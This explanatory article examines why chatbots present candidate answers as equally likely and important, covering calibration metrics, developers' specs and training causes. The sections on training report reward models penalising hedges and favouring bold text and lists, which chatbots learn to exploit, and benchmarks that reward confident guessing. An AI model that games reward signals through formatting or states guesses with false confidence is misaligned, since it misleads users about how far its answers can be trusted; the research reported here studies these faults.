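# How chatbots can show which of several answers is more likely and which matters more

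## What is lost when every answer looks equally good?

A chatbot such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini answers questions in ordinary written language. It uses a large language model, a program that has learned from vast amounts of text to predict how a text continues. Some questions have one short answer. Open questions, such as why something happened, what to do about it or which product to buy, have several candidate answers, which are the answers a chatbot gives or could give. These differ in how likely they are to be right and in how much depends on them, but the usual format of a chatbot's reply shows neither difference.

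Take a user who has woken with a headache several days running and asks a chatbot why. The chatbot replies with four bullet points, each followed by a sentence of explanation in the same even tone:

- Dehydration
- Poor sleep
- Caffeine withdrawal
- A carbon monoxide leak

All four causes are plausible. Morning headaches affect 5 to 8% of people and have many causes, according to *Morning Headaches as a Specific Obstructive Sleep Apnea Characteristic*. Suppose that among users with this complaint, the main cause is dehydration with probability 0.50, poor sleep with 0.30, caffeine withdrawal with 0.15, carbon monoxide with 0.02 and something else with 0.03. These numbers are invented for illustration, but the one for carbon monoxide can be compared with measurements. In *Screening patients for unintentional carbon monoxide exposure in the Emergency Department*, Jarman, Atkinson and colleagues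 (2023) tested the blood of 4,175 patients who came to four English hospitals with symptoms that carbon monoxide can cause, including 545 with headache. They found raised levels in 0.62% of the patients. Earlier hospital studies had found 0.1 to 7.1%, so the invented figure of 0.02, or 2%, is within the range.

The bullets don't show the user that dehydration is the most likely cause, twenty-five times as likely as a carbon monoxide leak, or that the leak is the cause to check first. Carbon monoxide has no colour or smell. The Department of Health's *Carbon Monoxide Poisoning* (2013), a letter from England's chief medical and nursing officers to doctors, put accidental deaths from it at around 40 a year in England and Wales. Headache is the most common symptom, occurring in about 90% of poisonings. According to the letter, some patients had died after doctors advised them to stay at home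 and keep warm. The user can make a first check in a minute by asking whether anyone else in the house is ill, whether the symptoms ease outdoors, whether the heating and cooking appliances are in good repair, and whether there is an alarm.

### Confidence, priority and salience

*Confidence* is the probability a system assigns to an answer being correct, whether or not the system shows it. People use the word more loosely in everyday speech. Those interviewed for *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) all wanted to know how confident a chatbot was in its reply, but they disagreed about what the word meant, and several switched between conflicting meanings within one interview.

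*Priority* is how early and how much an answer deserves the reader's attention, given its likelihood and stakes. Doctors have long distinguished it from probability. Cahan and Cimino (2017), in *A Learning Health Care System Using Computer-Aided Diagnosis*, point out that the most probable disease may have little effect on the patient's outcome, while missing a less likely but severe one can have grave consequences. They also consider urgency, since some conditions need immediate action and others can safely wait. In the headache example, dehydration has the highest confidence, but the leak has the highest priority.

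*Salience* is how strongly position, length, type or wording draws the reader to one part of an answer. Shuffling the four bullets changes their salience but not the probability of a leak, which stays at 0.02. Even bullets that look identical differ in salience, because people remember items near the beginning and end of a list better than those in the middle. *The Keyhole Effect* (Reddy, 2026) applies this finding from memory research to long chats. A good presentation matches salience to either confidence or priority and makes clear which one.

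*Flattening* is presenting answers as equally likely or equally important when they are not. Doctors do it too. In *How and why do doctors communicate diagnostic uncertainty*, doctors explaining written test cases indicated how certain they were only about half the time, with phrases such as "most likely". In a case of altered bowel habit, half of them presented irritable bowel syndrome as a definite diagnosis. Many also left out an important possibility. In a case of anaemia, 83% named a possible benign cause but only 42% mentioned cancer, although the tests under way were partly to look for it.

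### A list, a set of responses, a long response

The headache reply lists several possible causes in one response. At least when the question is about the main cause, only one of them can be correct, so their probabilities cannot add up to more than 1, and raising the probability of one lowers that of the others.

Flattening also occurs when a chatbot returns several whole responses to one prompt. Google occasionally shows users of AI Studio, its tool for developers, two responses side by side and asks which they prefer. ChatGPT has done the same, as a user complained in *Give users an option to opt out of response selection*. A user who does not know the subject has little to go on except style. Microsoft offers a more deliberate version called Model Council, which sends one question to research agents built on GPT and on Claude, keeps both full reports and adds a summary of where they agree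 and diverge. The summary shows the reader where to look harder, but where the reports diverge, the reader still needs to know which is more likely to be right.

The loss is hardest to see in a single long response that makes many claims. A page of advice on headaches might contain twenty factual statements, all in the same declarative sentences. If each has a probability of 0.95 and they are independent, the chance that all twenty are true is 0.95 to the twentieth power, or about 0.36. On average one of them is false, and nothing on the page distinguishes it from the other nineteen. All twenty could be true together, so their probabilities need not add up to 1. Reddy argues that some of this loss comes from the medium, because running text is a single line of words and information with more structure than that loses some of its structure when written out. The argument is about data analysis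 and has not yet been tested experimentally, but it fits the long response well, since a table can list probabilities in a column, while in a paragraph the writer has to put each one into words.

### Why the model's own probabilities stay out of sight

At each step of writing, a language model computes a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one, based on the text so far. The software picks a token, often by a random draw that favours the likelier ones, adds it to the text, and runs the model again. *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook, covers this process (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026). The chat program shows the reader only the chosen tokens, not the probabilities.

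Printing token probabilities beside a list of headache causes would not show the user how likely each cause is. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the probability of a token from the probability that an answer is correct. Once the model has written "carbon" in the list, the probability that the next token is "monoxide" is close to 1, but the probability of a leak is still 0.02. Token probabilities also depend on wording. "Dehydration" and "not drinking enough water" are the same answer, but its probability is split between the two phrases.

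A model's choices also don't have to match the odds of the event it is writing about. In the tests behind *Certain but not Probable?* (2025), GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-Chat simulated a coin flip and a die roll several times. Both gave "heads" and "4" every time. A model's consistency in writing "heads" is not evidence that a coin is more likely to land that way.

Some developers cannot access the token probabilities either. A post in the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* quotes an error message from OpenAI's API stating that reasoning models do not support them. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, a developer reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash no longer return them, although the older 2.5 Flash did.

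A model defines probabilities over whole responses. *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026) draws several responses to the same prompt to see how they are spread, which is one of several ways to estimate confidence. A chatbot can also write a number beside each answer. Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) trained a model to do this in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*. For an underweight patient with a fever who was coughing up blood, it listed tuberculosis at 0.40, pneumonia at 0.30 and bronchitis at 0.30.

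### What makes a stated probability good

A confidence score beside an answer helps only if it is reliable. The usual test is calibration, which means that about 70% of the answers given 70% confidence are right. Researchers check this over many answers, because a single answer is either right or wrong. As a small example, suppose a chatbot answers ten unrelated questions. It gives five answers a confidence of 0.9, and four of them are right. It gives the other five a confidence of 0.3, and two of them are right.

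The Brier score, where lower is better, is the average squared gap between stated confidence and outcome, with a right answer counted as 1 and a wrong one as 0.

- Four right answers at 0.9 contribute (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 each, or 0.04.
- One wrong answer at 0.9 contributes (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81.
- Two right answers at 0.3 contribute (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49 each, or 0.98.
- Three wrong answers at 0.3 contribute (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09 each, or 0.27.

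The total is 2.10, and dividing by ten gives a Brier score of 0.21.

Expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average gap between confidence and accuracy after answers are grouped by confidence. In the group at 0.9 the accuracy is 0.8, and in the group at 0.3 it is 0.4. Both gaps are 0.1, so the ECE is 0.10. The result depends on how the answers are grouped, a weakness that *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) discusses. With all ten answers in one group, the average confidence and the accuracy are both 0.6, so the ECE is zero, even though the answers and their stated confidences are the same.

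A worse problem arises if a second chatbot gives the same ten answers and attaches a confidence of 0.6 to every one. Six of the ten are right, so it is perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of zero, but its user can't tell which four to distrust. Finlay and colleagues and *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) both warn of this case. A useful system must also separate right answers from wrong ones, which researchers call discrimination. They commonly measure it with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. The ten answers make 24 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. With the first chatbot's varied numbers, the right answer has the higher confidence in 12 pairs, ties in 10 and has the lower in 2, which gives an AUROC of 17/24, or 0.71.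 With 0.6 throughout, every pair ties, so the AUROC is 0.50, the same as guessing.

| Confidence stated for the ten answers | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varied: 0.9 for five, 0.3 for five | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.71 |
| Uniform: 0.6 for all ten | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| Varied and corrected: 0.8 for five, 0.4 for five | 0 | 0.20 | 0.71 |

The uniform chatbot has a better ECE than the varied one but a worse Brier score. Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2026) explain why in *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling*. The Brier score equals the calibration error, plus the uncertainty in the outcomes, minus the resolution, which is how much accuracy differs between answers with different stated confidence. Uncertainty is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 in every row of the table. The varied chatbot has a calibration error of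 0.01 and a resolution of 0.04, so it scores 0.21. The uniform one has zero calibration error and zero resolution, so it scores 0.24. Lamb and colleagues also describe the opposite failure, in which a system that gives 0.9 to a wrong answer and 0.99 to a right one ranks them perfectly but is badly overconfident.

In real systems too, the best-calibrated model may not be the best at telling true answers from false ones. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) compares models that judge scientific hypotheses. The model that best told true hypotheses from false ones, with an AUROC of 0.820, had a calibration error of 0.066, while the lowest error among the models was 0.032. It also had a better Brier score than the models with that lowest error. Poor calibration is easier to repair afterwards than a poor ability to tell true from false. Passing every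 number through one fitted curve can turn 0.9 and 0.3 into 0.8 and 0.4, as in the last row of the table, but no such curve can separate answers that all started at 0.6.

The headache list has the same problem. The four probabilities add up to 0.97, an average of about 0.24. A chatbot that printed "24%" beside every bullet would be calibrated, since over many such users about 24% of the listed causes would prove to be the main one. But the user could no more tell which cause was more likely than with the bare bullets. The Brier score does penalise this. If the true probability is p and the stated one is q, the expected squared gap is (q − p)² + p(1 − p), which is smallest when q equals p. Averaging this over the four bullets, as Puri and colleagues do over the answers in a list, gives 0.152 for the true probabilities and 0.184 for the uniform 24%.

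None of these measures accounts for priority. Suppose the chatbot gives the true probabilities for dehydration, poor sleep and caffeine withdrawal but puts the leak at zero. Its expected Brier score worsens by only 0.0001, but two in every hundred users go back to sleep while the leak poisons them.

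## How far do chatbots fail to show differences in confidence and importance?

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, have each published a document describing how they want their models to behave. Both documents call for honesty about uncertainty, which gives a standard for judging what the chatbots write.

### The developers' own standard

OpenAI built the 29 October 2026 edition of its Model Spec, announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, around five values. One is honesty and transparency, which according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) includes being truthful about what the model is uncertain about. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude says that Claude should convey neither more nor less confidence than it has. The Spec consists of principles and rules of action, while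 the constitution emphasizes character and virtue. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, thinks this contrast has widened.

A year earlier, OpenAI (2025) had given detailed guidance on expressing uncertainty in the Spec's edition of 27 October 2025. As a rule of thumb, the model was to express uncertainty whenever doing so would, or should, influence what the user does. It had to consider both how uncertain it was and how much harm a wrong answer could cause. That comes close to weighing confidence and priority together, but it covers only the harm from relying on a wrong answer. The danger for the user with the headache is ignoring an unlikely answer that is right. A model could follow this guidance in hedging all four causes and still list the carbon monoxide leak last.

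By default, the model was to use conversational phrases and avoid percentages unless someone asked for them. It was to say "I'm not sure" when it had no leading guess, and "I think" or "it might be" when it had one with a decent chance of being wrong. For uncertain quantities, it was to use round numbers or ranges. When asked how many species of large animals were lost in the last ice age, "over 100 species" was a good answer and "127 species" was a violation, because the exact figure implies more precision than the evidence supports. OpenAI's own examples were not entirely consistent on this, since one answer gave the population of Paraguay as "approximately 6,972,807".

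OpenAI also ranked the possible outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. This ranking alone does not determine when to hedge. If the outcomes are worth 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 points, and the answer has probability p of being right, stating it flatly averages 4p points, hedging averages 1 + 2p, and giving no answer scores 2. The flat statement scores highest when p is above 0.5, and giving no answer scores highest when p is below 0.5, so hedging is never the single best choice. If a confident wrong answer instead scores −6, the flat statement averages 10p − 6, and hedging is best when p is between 0.5 and 0.875. Hedging is therefore worthwhile only if confident errors are much worse than hedged ones. How much worse they are depends on the stakes, which the model has to judge for itself.

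This guidance was also a weak default. OpenAI placed it at the "guideline" level, the lowest in the Spec's order of authority, where context alone can override an instruction.

The 2026 edition of OpenAI's Model Spec removed most of the detailed style guidance. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports from the changelog that style should now follow users' preferences. Some stronger defaults remain, including that the model should approach questions objectively. It may argue one side if a user asks, but it should not do so on a guess that the user would like to hear it. Mowshowitz objects that OpenAI treated too much as style, since the deleted material included passages on loving humanity and being curious. Lists of answers raise a similar difficulty, because length, layout and wording determine which answers stand out as well as whether the reply suits the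 user's taste. A user who likes short bullet points of equal length may get a reply that hides which point matters.

OpenAI concedes that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) quotes this phrase from the October announcement, and the 2025 edition of the Spec also contained it. Guo and Wolfe (2026) released OpenAI's first full set of tests of how well models follow the Spec in March. The Spec covers honesty, risky situations, personality, style and much else, so a model could follow most of it and still handle uncertainty badly.

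### Does the wording match the model's confidence?

Independent researchers have measured uncertainty more directly, by comparing how sure a model sounds with how sure it is. They call the match between the two *faithful calibration*. Yona, Aharoni and Geva introduced the approach in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (2024), and later studies have built on it.

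The first step is to estimate the model's confidence by putting the same question to it repeatedly. If a chatbot blames dehydration in one reply, and six of ten further replies agree, its confidence in that claim is about 0.6. The second step is to rate how decisive the original sentence sounds to a reader, on a scale from 0 to 1. "The cause is dehydration" would rate close to 1, and "it might be dehydration" a good deal lower. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) gives the formula for a whole response of L sentences:

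F = 1 − (1/L) × Σ |decisiveness − confidence|

The sum is over the sentences in a response. A response scores 1 if every sentence sounds exactly as sure as the model is, and loses points if any sounds too sure or not sure enough.

The table shows the scores that three wordings of a hypothetical three-sentence response would get. The model's confidence in the sentences is 0.95, 0.6 and 0.3, and the decisiveness ratings are invented.

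| Wording | Decisiveness of the three sentences | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Flat statements throughout | 1, 1, 1 | 0.62 |
| The same hedge throughout | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.78 |
| A hedge fitted to each sentence | 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 | 0.95 |

A plain average of these scores over many questions would overrate a model that faced easy ones, because flat statements are nearly always faithful when the model is nearly always sure. Researchers therefore group the responses by the model's confidence and average across the groups, which gives a score called cMFG. *MetaFaith* (2025) uses ten groups. If their average confidences run evenly from 0.05 to 0.95 and each group counts equally, a model that states everything flatly scores 0.5.

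A model that gives every sentence a decisiveness of 0.5 scores 0.75 on the same assumptions, although its wording doesn't distinguish likely claims from doubtful ones. A rise in cMFG may therefore mean only that a model has become vaguer, not that it has begun to mark its doubtful claims. To guard against this, *MetaFaith* also computes a rank correlation between how sure each sentence sounds and how confident the model is in it, on which uniform hedging can't score well.

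Yona and colleagues found that models of the GPT-4 generation, given no special instructions, answered decisively almost every time, even when resampling showed considerable uncertainty. When prompted to express uncertainty, the models hedged, but their hedges corresponded poorly to how uncertain they were about each answer.

*MetaFaith* repeated the exercise on a wider range of models, varying their size, their later training, the subject and difficulty of the questions, and the prompt. Most of the models still failed. Ordinary requests to express uncertainty helped only marginally. A prompt modelled on how people monitor their own thinking did better, improving faithfulness by 61% in the best case, and human judges preferred the resulting answers to the originals 83% of the time. Because the prompt could improve the match this much without teaching the models any new facts, some of the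 failure lies in how models word their answers by default, rather than in a lack of information.

*MetaFaith* also found that methods for matching a model's confidence to its accuracy could make its wording less faithful. The two aims can conflict. GPT-4.1, which always answered "heads" in simulated coin flips, could sound certain and still be perfectly faithful by the resampling measure. A high score therefore means that the words reflect the model's consistency, not that the answer is likely to be true.

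Because the measure tests each sentence separately, it can also give a good score to a thoroughly flattened list. Each of the four bullets correctly names a possible cause of morning headaches, and a model would probably repeat all four in most of its samples. Its confidence in each would then be close to 1, so the measure would count the flat wording as faithful. But the user wanted to know what caused this headache, and none of the bullets is about that. The published scores are therefore better evidence about answers to factual questions than about answers to the open questions where flattening does most harm.

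These scores also mostly come from an older kind of model. The leading chatbots now often work through a problem at length before they answer. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that earlier research concentrated on models that do not reason this way, or on confidence in the final answer alone, and it extends the measurement to the reasoning itself. This matters because a model may weigh several causes in its reasoning, drop all but one, and answer without mentioning the others. Users can't always see that reasoning. OpenAI, for example, hides the full reasoning of some of its models and shows users at most a summary.

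### Can a model pick out what matters most?

Researchers have studied confidence far more than importance, partly because importance is harder to score. A factual answer can be marked right or wrong, but people can reasonably disagree about which of five causes of a war or a bankruptcy matters most.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has complained that a model asked such a question offers "5 plausible answers" and misses the crucial factor. He could mean that the model leaves the factor out, or that it includes the factor but gives it no more prominence than the rest. A better layout would help only in the second case.

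Ethan Fast devised a test in response to Patel's remark in 2026. GPT-5.4 answered each question ten separate times, giving ten theses each time. A judge then compared the hundred theses in pairs, picking the stronger of each two. This design can help separate the two faults. If the winning thesis appears in only one of the ten replies, a user who asks once has a 10% chance of seeing it. If it appears in all ten, usually in sixth place, the model can produce the idea consistently but doesn't put it first.

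However, the judge was also GPT-5.4. The contests rank theses by that model's own preferences, so a factor it habitually underrates will lose, and one it never proposes cannot enter. Patel complained about exactly such blind spots. Stricter checks would be to have people who know the subject rank the theses, or to use questions where later events have made the crucial factor clear. As one author's test of one model, it is better suited to showing how much a model's replies vary, and whether it can sort its own ideas, than whether it finds the right one.

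More systematic evidence comes from summarising, where a model has to decide what to leave out. In *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* (2025), Trienes, Schlötterer and colleagues asked 13 models to summarise texts from four collections at several lengths. They checked which questions about each text a reader could answer from each summary. By this measure, a model treats the information it keeps in its shortest summary as the most important.

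The models were highly consistent in what they kept when they summarised, and models of different sizes and from different developers largely agreed. But their priorities correlated only weakly with people's. The researchers also could not learn these priorities by asking the models to rate importance directly, because the ratings did not match what the models kept in their summaries.

The first finding is some evidence that models have a sense of importance. The other two are more troubling for chatbot users. Several chatbots may agree about what matters because they share a preference that readers don't. And if a user follows up by asking "which of these is the most important?", the chatbot may give a different ranking from the one that shaped its original answer.

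Summarising differs from giving advice, because the central point of a text may not be the most urgent one for its reader. A one-line summary of the headache reply, for example, would probably keep dehydration and omit the leak. Models' weak agreement with people about what is central to a document is a reason to doubt how well they judge stakes, but it doesn't measure this directly.

According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, a February 2026 update to GPT-5.2 Instant made it more reliably put the most important information first when users asked for advice or instructions. In May, the company described GPT-5.5 Instant as giving fewer overly long or bullet-heavy responses. The notes give no figures for either change. Using fewer bullets would not by itself show which answers are more likely or more important, since a paragraph can also give four causes equal weight.

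### Hedging everything

Chatbots also err by hedging everything equally. If the headache reply had put "possibly" before each of its four causes, it would not sound overconfident, but the repeated word would be as uninformative as "24%" beside every bullet. A standing notice that the chatbot can make mistakes is no more helpful, because it applies equally to the most and least reliable sentences.

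Anthropic and OpenAI both treat this as a fault. Anthropic's constitution lists needless caveats and deliberately vague answers as things Claude should avoid. OpenAI's 2025 Spec gave the example of a user who asks why one company wants to buy another when neither has explained the deal. Stating a motive as fact violated the Spec, and so did replying that it was hard to say and all just speculation. The approved answer's hedges were informative because they differed between claims. It separated what reports had suggested from what might also be true, and added that nobody had confirmed either.

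OpenAI applied the same reasoning to single answers. When a model correctly recalls a widely published string of characters, adding "if I remember correctly" is a minor fault. If it can't recall the string, it should recommend a tool that can compute it. A wrong guess is a violation even when introduced by "I believe", though a lesser one than the same guess stated without a hedge.

Users seem to have found the caveats excessive as well. OpenAI says its March 2026 update to GPT-5.3 Instant responded to user feedback and reduced both unnecessary caveats and "overly declarative phrasing". Removing caveats helps when the claims are well supported, because the doubtful claims become easier to spot, but it hides the doubt when the claims are doubtful. Counting hedges before and after the update would not distinguish these cases. That would require a sentence-by-sentence comparison of wording and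 confidence, which the release notes do not include.

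## Why does training make answers sound equally certain?

Developers first train a chatbot to predict the next token, a stage called pretraining. They then train it on example conversations, so that it answers questions instead of continuing them, and finally on feedback. Some feedback comes from people who compare responses, and some from automatic checks, such as whether the answer to a maths problem matches the solution. For both kinds, developers usually use reinforcement learning, which raises the probability of outputs that receive a high reward.

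A model has usable information about likelihood before the feedback starts. Two plots that OpenAI published in 2023, reprinted in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), show GPT-4's calibration on multiple-choice questions. The pretrained model was well calibrated, and its calibration was worse after reinforcement learning.

Pretraining pushes a model's probabilities towards the frequencies of real writing because of its loss, the quantity that training reduces. The loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the text that occurred. Suppose the texts that a model rates as likely get 80% of its probability but make up only 70% of real writing. Shifting some of that probability to other texts would reduce the loss, so training brings the two figures closer together. Training on feedback has a different objective, which does not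 by itself keep them matched.

Calibrated probabilities still don't produce cautious sentences. A model with no information about someone's birthday could spread its probability evenly over 365 dates, and the software would pick one at random and print it like any other fact. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. Such a guess will read differently from a well-known fact only if the model learns to express uncertainty in words, and several features of later training discourage that.

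### Raters and reward models mark down doubt

In preference training, a rater sees two responses to the same prompt and picks one. Developers use many such choices to train a reward model, which gives any response a score. The standard loss for one comparison is

−log σ(R(chosen) − R(rejected)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

Here R is the score, and σ converts the difference between two responses' scores into the predicted probability that a rater would pick the higher-scoring one. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the chatbot to score highly. If the reward model scores hedged answers too low, the chatbot can get more reward by dropping the hedges, even though it has learned nothing new about the subject.

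Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, looked for this bias at several points in the process. In four preference datasets, hedges appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the chosen ones, and in direct comparisons raters chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones. Emphatic phrases such as "I'm certain" were also slightly more common in the rejected texts. A reward model trained on these datasets greatly amplified the slight preference for plain statements. It gave them an average score of 4.03, compared with 0.82 for emphatic statements and −1.86 for hedged ones. Applying σ to the gap of 5.89 between plain and hedged statements gives a predicted preference of 99.7% for the plain version.

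That comparison is rough because the reward model scored only the openings of replies about capital cities, such as "I think it's", with no answer attached, while the datasets contain whole responses. Human raters may also have rejected some hedged texts because they were worse, since people often hedge when they know less. But the chatbots did change in the direction we would expect from the bias. In the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families, pretrained models wrote more hedges than expressions of certainty, and preference-trained models did the opposite.

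*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, four of them recent, on pairs of answers that were identical except that one began with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". All five models tended to score a wrong answer higher without those words. This is the reverse of OpenAI's 2025 Spec, which ranks a confident wrong answer last. When the right answer began with the hedge, the models' accuracy at picking it over a wrong one fell by 22.6% on average.

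The reward models had information about which answers were wrong, but the penalty on hedging masked it. Fein and colleagues averaged each model's internal activations for hedged answers and for direct ones, then removed the difference between the two averages from the model's calculations. Each model then scored direct answers higher on questions where it had ranked the answers correctly, and hedged answers higher where it had ranked them wrongly. Average accuracy on a general benchmark stayed at 70.1%.

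Fein and colleagues tested only one fixed phrase and did not examine whether chatbots pick up the bias from these reward models. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) examined this in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, using confidence stated as a number. They attached high confidence scores (7 to 10) and low ones (0 to 3) to identical responses. The reward models favoured the high scores, whether or not the response was good. On a test of common sense, chatbots mostly stated confidence at the top of the scale after preference training, but used more of the scale before it. Leng and colleagues then corrected the reward model and repeated the training. The resulting chatbots were better calibrated than ones trained on the same prompts with the uncorrected reward model. This is good evidence that the reward model causes some of the overconfidence, although the researchers used small models and measured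 numerical confidence rather than everyday wording.

Preference training is probably not the only source of the problem. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) reports that the use of hedges and similar phrases in pretraining text varies from one field to another. A chatbot may therefore sound surer about one subject than another because of how people write about it, regardless of how likely it is to be right.

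### Bold type and bullets lose their meaning

Raters also respond to how an answer looks. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) analysed 49,865 conversations in which users had voted between two chatbots' responses. The chosen responses averaged 192 words, compared with 160 for the rejected ones, and more often contained bold type and lists. These counts cannot separate the effect of format from that of content, because a better answer may also be longer and better organised.

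Zhang and colleagues ran a better-controlled test on automated judges. They took responses that contained bold type or a list, removed only that formatting, and paired each original with its stripped version. They used 200 pairs for each kind of formatting. An unbiased judge should pick the formatted version about half the time.

| Judge | Formatted version wins: bold | Formatted version wins: list |
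|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5% | 75.75% |
| Pairwise-model-Llama-3-8B | 97% | 93.5% |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 98% | 50.5% |
| OffsetBias-RM-Llama-3-8B | 77.5% | 84% |
| Zephyr-Beta-Mistral-7B | 37.5% | 50% |

The bias is common but not inevitable, as the last row shows. OffsetBias is an earlier reward model retrained to remove several other biases. The retraining reduced its preference for bold text but raised its preference for lists from 68.5% to 84%.

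A reward model can learn this bias from very little data. Zhang and colleagues removed every example with bold type or lists from a preference dataset, then added pairs in which the formatted version always won. When these pairs made up 0.7% of the data, the reward model's preference for lists rose from 51% to 77.5%, and its preference for bold from 57.5% to 88%. With only 0.14%, the preference for lists reached 71.5%. Chatbots trained with the biased reward models used more bold and more lists, especially when new responses were scored throughout training. Adding bold type is much easier than improving an answer, so chatbots trained by reinforcement learning quickly learn to raise their scores that way.

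Fein and colleagues found that several more recent reward models penalise length, apparently because their developers had selected training data to remove earlier models' preference for long answers. Some scored a short, wrong solution to a maths problem above a correct but wordy one. For a list of causes, a penalty on length could be as harmful as a reward for it, because saying how likely each cause is makes the list longer.

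Format matters here because emphasis depends on contrast. In the headache list, bolding only the carbon monoxide leak could make it stand out, but bolding all four causes would not, and bolding scattered key terms can draw the eye away from the leak. Bullets have a similar effect. They give every cause the same indent and roughly the same length, and they replace sentences in which a writer would have said "most often", "less commonly" or "but rule this out first". If training rewards bold type and bullets wherever they fall, the chatbot has few ways left to mark the item that deserves attention. That conclusion is an inference, because Zhang and colleagues tested whether formatting was present, not whether it fell in the right place.

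### Tests that reward guessing

A student who is unsure of an exam answer often guesses, because a blank earns nothing. Kalai and colleagues argue that language models are in the same position. Most benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with 10% confidence in its best guess earns 0.1 points on average by guessing and 0 by abstaining. Some answer always has a chance of being right, so abstaining is never the best choice. Of the ten popular benchmarks the researchers examined, nine gave "I don't know" no credit and one gave partial credit.

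A penalty for errors can make guessing worse than abstaining. If a wrong answer loses L points, a guess with confidence p scores p − L(1 − p) on average. Abstaining scores 0, so guessing is better only when p is greater than L/(1 + L). The examiner sets L = t/(1 − t) to make guessing worthwhile only above a confidence threshold t. The table gives the average score from guessing at four levels of confidence.

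| Penalty for a wrong answer | Threshold for guessing | 10% confident | 60% confident | 80% confident | 95% confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 50% | −0.80 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 75% | −2.60 | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 9 | 90% | −8.00 | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested how a simple safeguard performs under different scoring rules. Four leading models from late 2025 each answered 4,326 factual questions twice, and abstained when they judged that their two answers disagreed. For GPT-5, the safeguard lowered accuracy from 0.49 to 0.42, but raised the score from 0.05 to 0.28 when each error carried a penalty of 1. The other three models showed the same pattern, so a developer who chose between versions by accuracy would reject the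 one that makes fewer errors.

The researchers also tried stating the scoring rule in the question so that the models could adjust to it. The models abstained more when the penalty was higher, but not enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard and would have done better by answering "I don't know" to everything.

Kalai and colleagues argue that developers optimise for benchmark scores when they choose data and methods, but their experiment did not train any models, so it does not show that this incentive affects training. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, found that standard reinforcement learning could cut the rate at which models declined unanswerable questions by more than 80%. When unanswerable maths problems made up 10% of the training, the models largely went back to declining such questions,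 with little loss of accuracy on solvable ones. According to *Abstain-R1* (2026), many training objectives reward producing an answer even when the question cannot be answered. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026), changing the reward for "I don't know" directly shifted the balance between accuracy and wrong answers.

This explains why chatbots answer when they should abstain, but it explains their tone less well. If a grader checks only the final answer, "It was probably 1912" and "It was 1912" get the same mark. Such grading does not teach a model the difference between the two sentences, but it does not favour the blunter one either. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that sorting responses into correct, wrong and abstaining leaves out wording such as "I would guess".

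### Rewarding one right answer narrows the output

Training on problems with checkable answers may also leave a model with less uncertainty to express. Developers sample several of the model's attempts at each problem and raise the probability of those that pass the check. When each right answer earns one point, this training favours putting all the probability on the answer most likely to be right.

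Suppose a chatbot has to name one cause for each user in the headache example, with its invented numbers. If it names every cause, including "something else", as often as that cause is really to blame, it is right 0.50² + 0.30² + 0.15² + 0.02² + 0.03² of the time, or about 36%. If it always names dehydration, it is right 50% of the time. When training rewards right answers, a typical step raises the probability of an answer that is right more often than the chatbot's current average and lowers the probability of one that is right less often. Dehydration is right 50% of the time, so the chatbot names it more. Poor sleep is right 30% of the time, which is below the 36% average, so the chatbot names it less. As dehydration's share grows, the average rises towards 50% and the chatbot names every other cause less and less. By the end, its choices no longer show that poor sleep is fifteen times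 as likely as a leak.

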